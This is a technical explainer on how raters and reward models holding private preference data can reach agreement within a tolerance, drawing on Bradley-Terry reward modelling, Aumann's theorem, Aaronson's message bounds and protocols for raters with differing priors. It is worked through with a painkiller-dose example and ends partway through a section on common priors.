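# Reaching consensus among raters and reward models that hold private preference data

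## What raters, private preference data and agreement within a tolerance are

Developers of language models have no formula for the quality of a response, so they show people, or other models, two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the language model towards the kind of response that wins. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A *rater* is any participant that judges responses using its own data, such as a paid annotator, a hospital or another model. Its *preference data* are records of which of two responses it preferred, or scores from which such comparisons follow. A *reward model* is a model fitted to preference data that scores how good each response is. A *policy* is the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns each possible response a probability.

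Usually one developer gathers all the comparisons and fits a single reward model to them. Sometimes this is impossible because several raters hold data that the others cannot see. Each rater can still estimate how good a response is, send messages about that estimate, and revise it based on the others' messages until the estimates are close enough. The raters then agree within a tolerance, which is a chosen limit on how far apart their estimates can be.

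### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches. Write x for a prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses to it, and r(x, y) for the reward of a response. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

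Suppose the first response has a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1. The gap is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that a rater prefers the first response is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probability is 50% with no gap, 88% with a gap of 2, and more than 99% with a gap of 5. The formula treats preferences as noisy, so with a gap of 1 a rater still prefers the lower-reward response in 27% of comparisons.

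Fitting a reward model means inferring rewards from choices. For each recorded comparison, the developer computes the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice, takes the negative logarithm, and adjusts the model to make the total across comparisons small. A comparison adds 0.31 to the total if the model scores the chosen option 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen option 1 point below. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

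Preference data contain little information about each response. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares reward model training with a public arena in which people compare chatbots. The arena had 130 competitors and over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 matches per competitor. In reward model training, each response is a competitor and typically appears in only one comparison. The model has to infer a response's reward from similar responses, so a rater's estimate depends heavily on which comparisons that rater holds.

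### Why raters need a common scale

The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant C(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x has no effect. The constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent, and prove that they yield the same preference probabilities. They also prove that the constant does not change the best policy, at least under the usual training objective, which rewards good responses and penalises distance from a reference model.

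A developer with a single reward model can therefore ignore the constant, but two raters comparing rewards cannot, because the gap between their raw rewards for a response doesn't show whether their preferences agree. Suppose rater A's model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and rater B's model gives them 7 and 6. Both models predict that the first response wins 73% of the time, yet their rewards for each response differ by 5. If rater C's model gives the same responses 2 and 3, it matches A's reward for the first response exactly but predicts the opposite preference.

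Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, faced this problem when they combined several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their outputs. The result is meaningless if each model's rewards are shifted by a different constant. They therefore added a small penalty in training on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. This pushes the sum towards zero, so that A's 2 and 1 and B's 7 and 6 both become 0.5 and −0.5. Models fitted to labels on single responses, such as toxicity ratings, do not have this problem.

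Rescaling rewards can cause problems, as shifting them can. Proofs about agreement usually assume that the quantity to be agreed on, called an *objective*, runs from 0 to 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness are examples. Any finite list of rewards can be rescaled to fit that range. But if each rater sets its own worst response to 0 and its own best to 1, rewards of 0 and 1 and rewards of 0 and 5 both become 0 and 1, although one rater expects a 73% preference for the better response and the other a nearly certain one. One solution is for every rater to report the probability that a response would beat a fixed reference response to the same prompt. This probability lies between 0 and 1, doesn't depend on an arbitrary constant, and preserves the strength of the preference.

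Agreement within a tolerance concerns the sizes of rewards as well as their order, which may be more than anyone needs. Sun and colleagues point out that the order is enough to pick the best response, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do.

### Why the data stay private, and what raters send instead

One reason is legal. Medical confidentiality or data protection rules may bar a hospital from sharing the conversations its clinicians judged, and a contract may bind a company in the same way. Another reason is cost. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) wanted several human judgements for each pair of responses, but re-annotating existing datasets was too expensive, so they used synthetic judgements from a language model instead. Published datasets can also leave out individual raters' judgements. The creators of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two widely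 used preference datasets, had released only aggregated labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained their support to publish the individual ones.

Some preference data exist only in a person's judgement. A psychiatrist who finds a reply to a suicidal user too cold draws on years of treating patients, and could not put that experience in a file even if the law allowed it.

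Instead of their private data, participants can share anything from one bit to an entire model. A rater may send a yes-or-no safety flag, a comparison, or a score on a five-point scale. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters divide probability among the candidate answers, so that they can show when a preference is mild. Institutions with enough data to fit a reward model locally can send its parameters.

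They can also send a policy, which is less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues show that if π is the best policy for a reward r, then

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets how heavily training penalises distance from it, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Anyone who has the reference model and knows β can read the sender's rewards off the policy, up to the familiar constant per prompt. Take β = 1. If the policy doubles the reference probability of one response and halves that of another, the implied gap is log 4, about 1.39, and the implied preference is 80%.

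### States, priors and knowledge partitions

The theory takes three notions from the study of knowledge in game theory to describe precisely what a rater knows and what a message changes. A *state* is one full description of the case the raters are judging. A *prior* is the set of probabilities a rater gives to the states before it sees its private data. A *knowledge partition* groups together the states that a rater cannot tell apart with what it knows.

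Suppose a chatbot has told a user how much of a painkiller to give, and two raters, a pharmacist and a clinic, judge how harmless the answer is. The pharmacist can tell whether the stated amount is a correct adult dose. The clinic has the patient's file and can tell whether the patient is an adult or a child. These two facts combine into four possible states, and both raters start by giving each state a probability of one quarter.

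| State | Dose | Patient | Harmlessness | Pharmacist's estimate | Clinic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | correct | adult | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| s₂ | correct | child | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| s₃ | wrong | adult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| s₄ | wrong | child | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The pharmacist's partition is {s₁, s₂}, {s₃, s₄}, and the clinic's is {s₁, s₃}, {s₂, s₄}. A *reward estimate* is the value a rater currently expects the objective to have. When the dose is correct, the pharmacist averages 1.0 and 0.4 to get an estimate of 0.7. When the patient is a child, the clinic averages 0.4 and 0.0 to get 0.2.

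The partition determines what a rater knows, and the prior affects the estimate the rater forms from that knowledge. For example, a pharmacist who thought that only one such question in ten concerned a child would know just as much about the dose but would put the answer at 0.94 instead of 0.7.

Now suppose the true state is s₂ and the pharmacist sends its estimate, 0.7. The clinic knows which states the pharmacist can tell apart, so it can infer that a wrong dose would have produced the message 0.1. It rules out s₄, and its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is the true value. Theorists say that the message has refined the clinic's partition, meaning that it has split a group of states into smaller ones. This step requires each rater to know the other's partition, but not which group the other is in. The convergence theorems address whether a series of such steps must end in agreement,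 which depends on the priors.

### The criterion of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states the target for any number of objectives and raters at once. There are M objectives and N raters. Objective j is a function f_j that gives each state a value between 0 and 1, and it comes with a tolerance ε_j and a permitted failure rate δ_j. After the last message, the raters have reached (M, N, ε, δ)-agreement if, for every objective j and every pair of raters i and k,

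Pr( | E_i[f_j | Π_i] − E_k[f_j | Π_k] | ≤ ε_j ) > 1 − δ_j.

Rater i's reward estimate, E_i[f_j | Π_i], is the average of the objective f_j under i's own prior, over the states that i's partition has not ruled out. For a single objective and two raters, the name shortens to (ε, δ)-agreement. Agreement is exact when both tolerances are zero.

In the painkiller case with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the raters' estimates are within 0.2 of each other before any message only in s₁ and s₄. The condition therefore holds with probability one half, but the criterion requires more than 95%. With ε = 0.5, the raters would count as agreeing before exchanging any messages. The table also shows that meeting the criterion does not guarantee accurate estimates. In s₁ the raters are within tolerance, at 0.7 and 0.6, but the answer is harmless.

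Every pair of raters has to agree on every objective, so the number of conditions grows quickly. Four raters and five objectives make 30 conditions.

Nayebi intends the criterion to describe how developers train language models on human feedback, and matches each of its parts to that practice. The objectives are qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy. The raters are human annotators, generalist or expert, together with AI systems. A state is a prompt or a longer exchange with its context, including any record of the tools the model used. Rare hazards add more states. The messages are pairwise preferences, scores and safety flags. Agreement corresponds to a reward model that is consistent across raters, or to an aggregate of preferences that has stabilized.

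The criterion differs from ordinary practice in one important way: it has raters receive messages and revise their estimates, which in practice they mostly do not do. Padmakumar and colleagues describe the convention as one binary judgement from one annotator per pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that when there are several annotators, developers commonly take the majority vote. The labels go into a dataset, and no information goes back to the annotators. Nayebi also deliberately assumes that raters are ideal reasoners, because a difficulty that arises even for them will arise for everyone else. The mapping is still useful as an account of what would have to be true for raters to count as agreed.

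### Different information and different values

The symbol f_j has an index for the objective but none for the rater, because every rater in the criterion is estimating the same function. Their estimates differ because they have different priors and different private data. Park and colleagues instead assume that each of N raters has their own reward function r_i. They illustrate the difference with two questions about smartphones. "Which company is the biggest?" has a factual answer, so a rater who gets it wrong lacks a fact. The answer to "Which company is best at making phones?" depends on what the rater wants from a phone.

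In the painkiller case, the pharmacist and the clinic disagree in s₂ because each lacks information the other has, and once both know the state, both say 0.4. Suppose instead that the clinic takes any risk to a child far more seriously and values s₂ at 0.1. Then even with full information, they can still be 0.3 apart. The pharmacist can learn from a message that the clinic cares more about children, but that is no evidence that the pharmacist's own figure is mistaken. Raters can close the gap by exchanging information if they want the same thing, but otherwise they need a rule for combining their conflicting preferences, and someone has to choose that rule.

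Many studies record disagreement among raters, but these records do not show which of the two produced it. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. If five independent raters each gave the most common answer 75% of the time, all five would give it only 24% of the time. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and a pair of annotators agreed in 56% of cases. Two people tossing coins would agree in 50%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.118. Chance agreement also matters for an older and better-known figure, the 72–77% agreement that Ouyang and colleagues reported among their 40 contractors. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects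 that they made no allowance for chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs of responses, annotators had opposed preferences on 39% of the pairs, leaving aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each, the share was 24%. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement, allowing several per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Prompts that left the task unclear accounted for 20% and 22%, and errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or weighed differently, for 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and little from mistakes. That seems right about length, which is largely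 a matter of taste. An unclear prompt looks more like missing information, since one more sentence from the user could settle what they wanted. If so, messages could remove a fair part of the disagreement.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence on differences of values. In the study, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among four responses to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four to differ in values, for instance between religious and secular outlooks. Most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but in every country a substantial share leaned clearly each way. If one reply to a grieving user appeals to faith and another does not, no further fact about the replies would make everyone prefer the same one. Because the researchers picked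 the responses to bring such differences out, the study shows that the differences exist but is weaker evidence of how often they decide an ordinary comparison.

Expert raters also disagree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses that four language models had written to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together on the scales and practice items, then worked alone, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Suicidal ideation was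 among the types of risk with the most disagreement. Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different outlooks. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the person would come back for help, and the third put cultural context first.

Part of the gap may come from differences in how strictly the psychiatrists used the scale. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of the responses, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. A steady difference in strictness lowers this kind of correlation, but it would cancel out in a comparison between two responses, as the constant does in the Bradley-Terry formula. Jafari and colleagues interpret the pattern as a conflict of clinical philosophies that averaging cannot resolve. The interviews support this interpretation, but only for three people in one field. The psychiatrists also had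 no chance to see one another's scores and reasons and revise their own, so the study does not show how much of the disagreement such an exchange would have removed.

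## How exchanging expectations brings raters with the same prior together

If two raters start from the same prior and their reward estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. Aumann proved this in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), and later protocols in which raters exchange expectations build on his result. A *common prior* is a single set of probabilities from which both raters could have reached their present beliefs by taking in their private data. Their data may have nothing in common, and neither needs to know what the other has seen. Aumann wrote about the probability of an event, but his proof works for any objective between 0 and 1.

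### What common knowledge adds

Something is *common knowledge* between two raters if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each come to class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student says it aloud to the class, it becomes common knowledge.

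The theorem fails if the raters only know each other's estimates, as Aumann shows with four equally likely states. Suppose a response is acceptable in states 1 and 4. Rater A can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}, rater B can tell {1, 2, 3} from {4}, and the true state is 1. A puts the chance that the response is acceptable at 1/2, and B puts it at 1/3. Each knows the other's estimate, because B's would be the same in state 2 and A's is the same in every state. But B cannot rule out state 3, where A would not know whether B's estimate was 1/3 or 1. So B does not know that A knows B's estimate, and their estimates remain different.

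The gap between their expectations closes if they announce them to each other. B announces 1/3. A already knew that this was B's expectation, but the announcement publicly rules out state 4. In state 3, A would now be certain that the response was unacceptable, so when A repeats 1/2, B can rule out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof of the theorem builds a set of states, P, starting from the true state and repeatedly adding every state that either rater cannot tell apart from one already in P, until there is nothing left to add. P then consists of whole groups from A's partition, and also of whole groups from B's. If A's estimate q_A is common knowledge, A must have that same estimate in each of its groups inside P, so the average of the objective over P is q_A. By the same reasoning, the average over P is q_B. With a common prior, P has only one average, so q_A = q_B.

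Raters who misread or miss some messages never quite reach common knowledge. In *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026) show that the theorem degrades gradually. They assume that each rater recognises a set like P with a small error, and that the estimates lie within stated ranges on nearly all of it. The gap between the estimates then has an upper bound that depends only on the sizes of the errors and the widths of the ranges.

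### Taking turns to announce an estimate

Aumann's theorem describes raters whose estimates are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, restate a process they had introduced in 1982 for getting there. One rater announces its estimate. The other discards every state in which the first would have announced something different, revises its own estimate, and announces that. If Π_B(s) is the group of states that B considers possible when the true state is s, and E_A(s) is the estimate A announces there, B's new group is

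Π_B(s) ∩ {s′ : E_A(s′) = E_A(s)}.

The two raters then continue to take turns announcing their expectations. On any finite set of states, the announcements provably stop changing after finitely many steps, and the raters then agree.

Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates the process with nine equally likely states, which can serve as a child's possible ages, from one to nine, in a rating task. A chatbot has recommended a dose of a children's medicine that is right only for a child aged three or four. Rater A's record shows whether the child is aged 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and rater B's shows whether the child is aged 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The child is one year old, and each rater announces the probability that the dose is acceptable.

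| Message | Sender | Estimate | Ages the message rules out | Ages left for someone who hears only the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1–6 |
| 2 | B | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1–4 |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | 4 | 1–3 |
| 4 | B | 1/3 | none | 1–3 |

A knows that the child is one, two or three, and the dose suits one of those ages, so A announces 1/3. A would have announced the same for a child of four to six and 0 for an older child, so B can infer only that the child is six or younger. B already knew that the child was under five, so it keeps its estimate and announces 1/2. B would have announced 0 for a child of five or six, but A had already ruled out those ages and repeats 1/3.

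A's repetition of its estimate lets B rule out four. If the child were four, A would have known from its own record that the age was 4–6 and from B's message that it was 1–4. A would then have known the age exactly and announced 1 instead of repeating itself. B therefore lowers its estimate to 1/3. The first two messages changed nobody's estimate, but without them B would have learned nothing from the third. In Liang's version, the raters announce simultaneously, and both repeat their estimates once before B changes its own.

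If the listener would learn something from an announcement in at least one state, the announcement splits at least one group in the listener's partition. Finitely many states allow only finitely many splits, so the process must end. Once an announcement by A and the reply by B both split no groups, each rater already knows the other's estimate in every state. The estimates are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. Liang bounds the process at fewer than n_A + n_B steps, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of groups in the two partitions. For the medicine example, that is fewer than six steps.

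The announcements give little indication of how close the exchange is to ending. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two ideal raters can repeat the same two conflicting estimates any number of times and then suddenly agree. In 2023 they proved that any finite sequence of announcements can begin a conversation between ideal raters, provided that whenever one rater announces 0 or 1, the other immediately agrees. One of their examples runs 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. Each repeated 1/4 rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain, until one rater has learned enough to move to 3/4. A developer who ended the exchange as soon as two announcements matched would have recorded 1/4, although the raters would have settled on 3/4 if they had continued.

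### Announcements as evidence

Raters who converge in this way are learning from each other's estimates rather than averaging them, although the result can look like an average. Aumann gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. One person has seen a single toss land heads and the other a single toss land tails, so they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. Each can work out what the other saw from the other's estimate, and both move to 1/2.

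A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the 1982 paper by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, gives an example in which two raters start with the same estimate and still learn from each other. A coin lands on the side it favours 90% of the time, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone tosses it twice. Each rater sees one of the two tosses, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the probability that the coin favours heads at 90%. When A announces this, B infers that A saw heads too, possibly on the other toss, and raises its estimate to about 94%. A's estimate then rises to the same figure. Compromise could not have produced this answer, because both raters started at 90%.

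How much a listener should revise its estimate depends on what evidence it thinks the message is based on. In a variant of Aumann's coin example, each person has tossed the coin without knowing how many times the other has. An estimate of 2/3 could then come from one toss or from three heads in four tosses. Both people should still revise their estimates, but they may have to keep announcing new ones until the two are equal.

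### Why the number of messages has a limit

The limit of n_A + n_B steps is of little use to raters with a lot of private data. If each of two hospitals has 20 yes-or-no facts about a case, each partition can contain over a million groups. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found a far lower limit by requiring (ε, δ)-agreement instead of exact agreement. Two raters who take turns announcing their expectations reach this agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the objective, the common prior or the amount of private data.

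His proof tracks the square of the estimates. Let a be the estimate A announces and b be B's estimate after hearing it. Both depend on the state, and avg(·) is the average over all states, weighted by the common prior.

Consider all the states in which A would make one particular announcement, say 0.7. The average of the objective over those states is 0.7. B, having heard the announcement, divides the same states into its own smaller groups and has an estimate for each. Dividing a set does not change its average, so B's estimates also average 0.7 over it. In other words, whatever value A announces, b averages to that value, which gives avg(ab) = avg(a²). Expanding the square of the gap then yields

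avg((b − a)²) = avg(b²) − 2 avg(ab) + avg(a²) = avg(b²) − avg(a²).

So the average square of the new estimate exceeds that of the announced one by exactly the average squared gap between them. If the raters have not reached (ε, δ)-agreement, the gap is larger than ε with probability at least δ, so the average squared gap is more than δε². The same argument applies to A's revised estimate when B announces b. Each message that leaves the raters short of agreement therefore adds more than δε² to the average square. Because the estimates lie between 0 and 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

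In the painkiller case from the previous section, the pharmacist's estimates are 0.7 for a correct dose and 0.1 for a wrong one, and their average square is 0.25. After the pharmacist announces them, the clinic's estimates equal the true values of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, and their average square is 0.30. The clinic's new estimates differ from the pharmacist's by 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The average square of these differences is 0.05, which equals the rise from 0.25 to 0.30. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the proof guarantees a rise of only 0.002 per message and so allows up to 500 messages. These raters need two, because the clinic's reply reveals the state to the pharmacist.

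Halving ε multiplies the limit by four, and halving δ doubles it. The ceiling of 1 is higher than necessary. The average square of an estimate starts no lower than the square of the objective's mean and never exceeds the average square of the objective, so it can rise by at most the objective's variance. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4. Replacing 1 with 1/4 lowers the limit from 500 to 125.

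Aaronson's bound does not depend on how much private data the raters hold. He contrasts this with the usual communication problem, in which two parties want to compute a function of their combined data. If each has n bits and the function is arbitrary, they generally need to exchange a number of bits proportional to n even to approximate it. Raters who only want to agree with each other can stop much earlier, but the value they agree on may be wrong.

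The guarantee's probability of 1 − δ is an average over the common prior, so before they begin, both raters can expect to agree, but in a particular case they may end up more than ε apart. Aaronson also counts the raters as successful if they agree at any step, even if a later message separates them again.

The proof also implies that a rater who announces 0.9 to a colleague whose last estimate was 0.05 should expect the colleague's next estimate to average 0.9, rather than a small concession such as 0.15. This rarely happens in human discussion. After announcing 0.7, the pharmacist expects the clinic to reply 1.0 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages 0.7.

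The limit on messages grows in proportion to the number of objectives. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) recovers Aaronson's order of growth by a different method and shows that two raters with a common prior need at most 3M/(δε²) messages when they announce estimates for M objectives together. With the tolerances above, five objectives would require at most 7,500 messages.

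### Messages with three values

An estimate is a real number that can have any number of digits, so limiting the number of messages doesn't limit how much information the raters exchange. Aaronson therefore gives a version in which each message has only three possible values, which two bits can encode. He imagines an observer, Charlie, who has the same prior as the raters and hears every message but has no private data. Both raters can always calculate Charlie's estimate, because they know everything he knows. On its turn, a rater sends "high" if its own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

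In the painkiller case with ε = 0.2, the margin is 0.05. Charlie starts at 0.4, the average over the four states. Suppose the dose is correct and the patient is a child. The pharmacist's estimate is 0.7, so it sends "high". This tells Charlie that the dose is correct, and Charlie moves to 0.7. The clinic's estimate is now 0.4, so it sends "low". It would have sent "high" for an adult, so Charlie and the pharmacist both infer that the patient is a child and move to 0.4.

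The proof again relies on an average square that must rise. If the two raters are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from Charlie. When that rater speaks, its message of "high" or "low" moves Charlie's estimate by more than ε/4. If that rater is the listener, it may still be far from Charlie when its turn comes, and then its own message moves Charlie's estimate. Otherwise the speaker's message has already closed much of the distance by moving Charlie's estimate or the listener's. Aaronson shows that the average square of one of the three estimates rises by at least δε²/512 with each of A's messages, which limits the total number of messages to 3072/(δε²).

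With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.5 million two-bit messages, so the result is useful for showing how the number of messages grows, but not as a practical estimate. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. Annotators often use labels this coarse, but they usually judge against a fixed scale. Here the reference point changes during the conversation, so the same three labels can convey finer and finer distinctions.

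### More than two raters

With N raters, each may be able to send messages to only some of the others. Aaronson represents this as a network with an arrow from one rater to another wherever the first can send to the second. The network must be *strongly connected*, meaning that a chain of arrows leads from every rater to every other. Suppose the pharmacist can send to the clinic but the clinic cannot reply. If the dose is correct and the patient is a child, the pharmacist's expectation stays at 0.7 and the clinic's at 0.4 forever.

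Parikh and Krasucki proved in 1990 that raters with a common prior on a strongly connected network all agree after finitely many messages if they never stop using any of the arrows. To limit the number of messages, Aaronson fixes the order in which raters speak. He picks one rater as the root and chooses two *spanning trees*, which are sets of arrows that link all the raters without loops. The arrows lead outward from the root in one tree and inward to the root in the other. On the outward pass, a rater sends its estimate only after hearing from the rater before it. On the inward pass, it waits until it has heard from all the raters further out on its branch. The two passes alternate, and each takes N − 1 messages, so information from any rater soon reaches all the others.

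Every pair of raters reaches (ε, δ)-agreement after on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages. Here d is the *diameter* of the network, the most steps a message needs to get from any rater to any other by the shortest route.

The proof tracks the lowest average square among the raters' estimates. After a message, the listener's average square is at least as high as the sender's and at least as high as its own was before, so within a few passes the minimum reaches at least the previous maximum. If two raters still disagree, a route between them through the root has at most 2d steps, so two neighbours on it must differ by at least 1/(2d) of the total gap. A message between those neighbours raises the average square of one of them to an amount of order δε²/d² above the old minimum, where the d² comes from squaring the gap between them. Within a few more passes, the minimum rises as well. The minimum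 cannot exceed 1, so the number of passes is of order d²/(δε²), and each pass takes about N messages.

The bound therefore depends heavily on the shape of the network. If one of ten raters exchanges messages with each of the other nine, the diameter is 2 and Nd² is 40. If the ten instead pass messages one way around a ring, the diameter is 9 and Nd² is 810, about 20 times as large. The spanning trees are convenient but not required, since Aaronson notes that a random order would also work if it spreads information quickly enough.

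The previous section's criterion of agreement applies to each pair of raters separately. If a developer wants all pairs to be within ε at the same time with probability 1 − δ, Aaronson suggests requiring each pair to fail with probability at most δ/N². For ten raters, this multiplies the bound by 100.

### What the proofs require of the raters

All these results assume that the raters are estimating the same objective. They also depend on four conditions that real raters may not meet.

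*Known partitions.* A listener has to know what the speaker would have announced in every other state. Aumann and Aaronson both argue that a full description of a state includes what each rater has learned in it, so anyone who knows the list of states also knows the partitions. This is logically sound, but it makes the list enormous. Aaronson mentions the objection that a brain would have to be larger than itself to reason about all the states that it and another brain could be in, and he leaves it unresolved. In practice, a hospital that has no idea what an outside annotator has read, or how carefully, cannot infer much from the annotator's 0.7. The LessWrong review concludes that people who get stuck in this way should share their observations and reasoning, but raters with private data may be unable to do that.

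Aumann's raters trust each other to report honestly. Suppose the patient is a child, and the pharmacist knows that the dose is correct but announces 0.1 instead of 0.7. The clinic concludes that the dose was wrong and becomes certain that the answer's harmlessness is 0, when the true value is 0.4. The protocol never checks a report against the data behind it.

The raters must update exactly by Bayes' rule. In the medicine example, B must notice that A's second 1/3 carries information that the first did not. If B ignores a repeated estimate, as a busy person might, A stays at 1/3 and B at 1/2 however often they speak. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree, and suggested systematic errors of judgement as one possible reason. Exact updating can also require an impractical amount of calculation, which the bounds on messages do not count.

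Both proofs assume a common prior. Aumann's requires the set P to have a single average, and Aaronson's requires both raters to weight the states alike when they average. If the pharmacist thinks that one patient in ten is a child and the clinic thinks that half are, neither requirement is met, and the pharmacist and the clinic can know each other's estimates and still differ.

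## Reaching agreement when raters start from different priors

A language model and the people who rate its responses have little reason to share a prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers a common prior unlikely even between two people, and gives a protocol that does not require one at the start. The raters exchange estimates until their beliefs could all have come from a single prior, then adopt that prior and continue as Aaronson's raters do. According to Nayebi's theorem, ideal raters with any priors will reach agreement this way after a limited number of messages. The theorem as stated fails in some very simple cases, including one with only two states.

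### How far apart two priors are

Nayebi measures the difference between priors by their *prior distance*, a notion from Hellman's 2013 work on almost common priors. For raters i and k with priors P_i and P_k, it is

ν = min over p of ( ‖P_i − p‖₁ + ‖P_k − p‖₁ ),

where p can be any prior over the states and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences across states. The formula looks for the prior that both raters could adopt with the least total change. If each rater has a single prior, ν is simply ‖P_i − P_k‖₁. It is 0 for identical priors and 2 for priors that have no possible state in common.

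In the painkiller case, suppose the pharmacist thinks one patient in ten is a child and the clinic thinks half are. Both think the dose is equally likely to be correct or wrong. The pharmacist's prior over s₁ to s₄ is then (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05), and the clinic's is 0.25 for each state. The two priors differ by 0.2 in each of the four states, so ν is 0.8.

With these private data, however, the difference causes no problem. The clinic has the patient's file, so its opinion about how many patients are children no longer affects its estimate. It would now hold the same beliefs if it had started from the pharmacist's prior. In general, a rater's prior affects its estimates only through the relative probabilities it assigns to states the rater cannot tell apart.

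The definition of prior distance allows for this, because P_i can also be the set of all priors that would give rater i its present beliefs. With P_i defined this way, ν is 0 in the painkiller case. Learning can reduce ν but never increase it, because any prior that fits a rater's beliefs before a message still fits them after the rater uses the message to rule out some states.

### The two stages

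Nayebi's algorithm takes the objectives one at a time and does the following for each.

1. The raters send their current estimates along the spanning trees of Aaronson's protocol and refine their partitions.
2. A subroutine checks whether some prior p reproduces the present beliefs of every rater. If none does, the raters return to step 1.
3. All the raters adopt p.
4. They run Aaronson's protocol from p until they reach (ε, δ)-agreement on the objective.

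Steps 1 and 2 are the first stage, and steps 3 and 4 are the second. To pass the check, p must give the states in each rater's groups the same relative probabilities as that rater does. For example, if the clinic considers s₁ and s₃ equally likely when it knows that the patient is an adult, p must make them equally likely too. These conditions are linear equations in the probabilities, so linear programming can find a suitable p or show that none exists.

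The definition of a common prior requires these equations for every pair of states within a group, but the algorithm printed in Nayebi (2025) imposes them only on pairs that no rater can tell apart. The painkiller case has no such pairs, so the printed algorithm would accept any p.

### When any beliefs fit a common prior

The first stage relies on a result from *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012). Hellman and Samet found that how often several people's beliefs could have come from one prior depends on their knowledge partitions.

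For two raters, a graph can show the result. Each group in either rater's partition is a node, and each state is an edge between the two groups that contain it. In the painkiller case, the nodes are "correct dose", "wrong dose", "adult" and "child". State s₁ joins "correct dose" to "adult", s₂ joins "correct dose" to "child", s₃ joins "wrong dose" to "adult", and s₄ joins "wrong dose" to "child". The four edges form a closed loop, or cycle.

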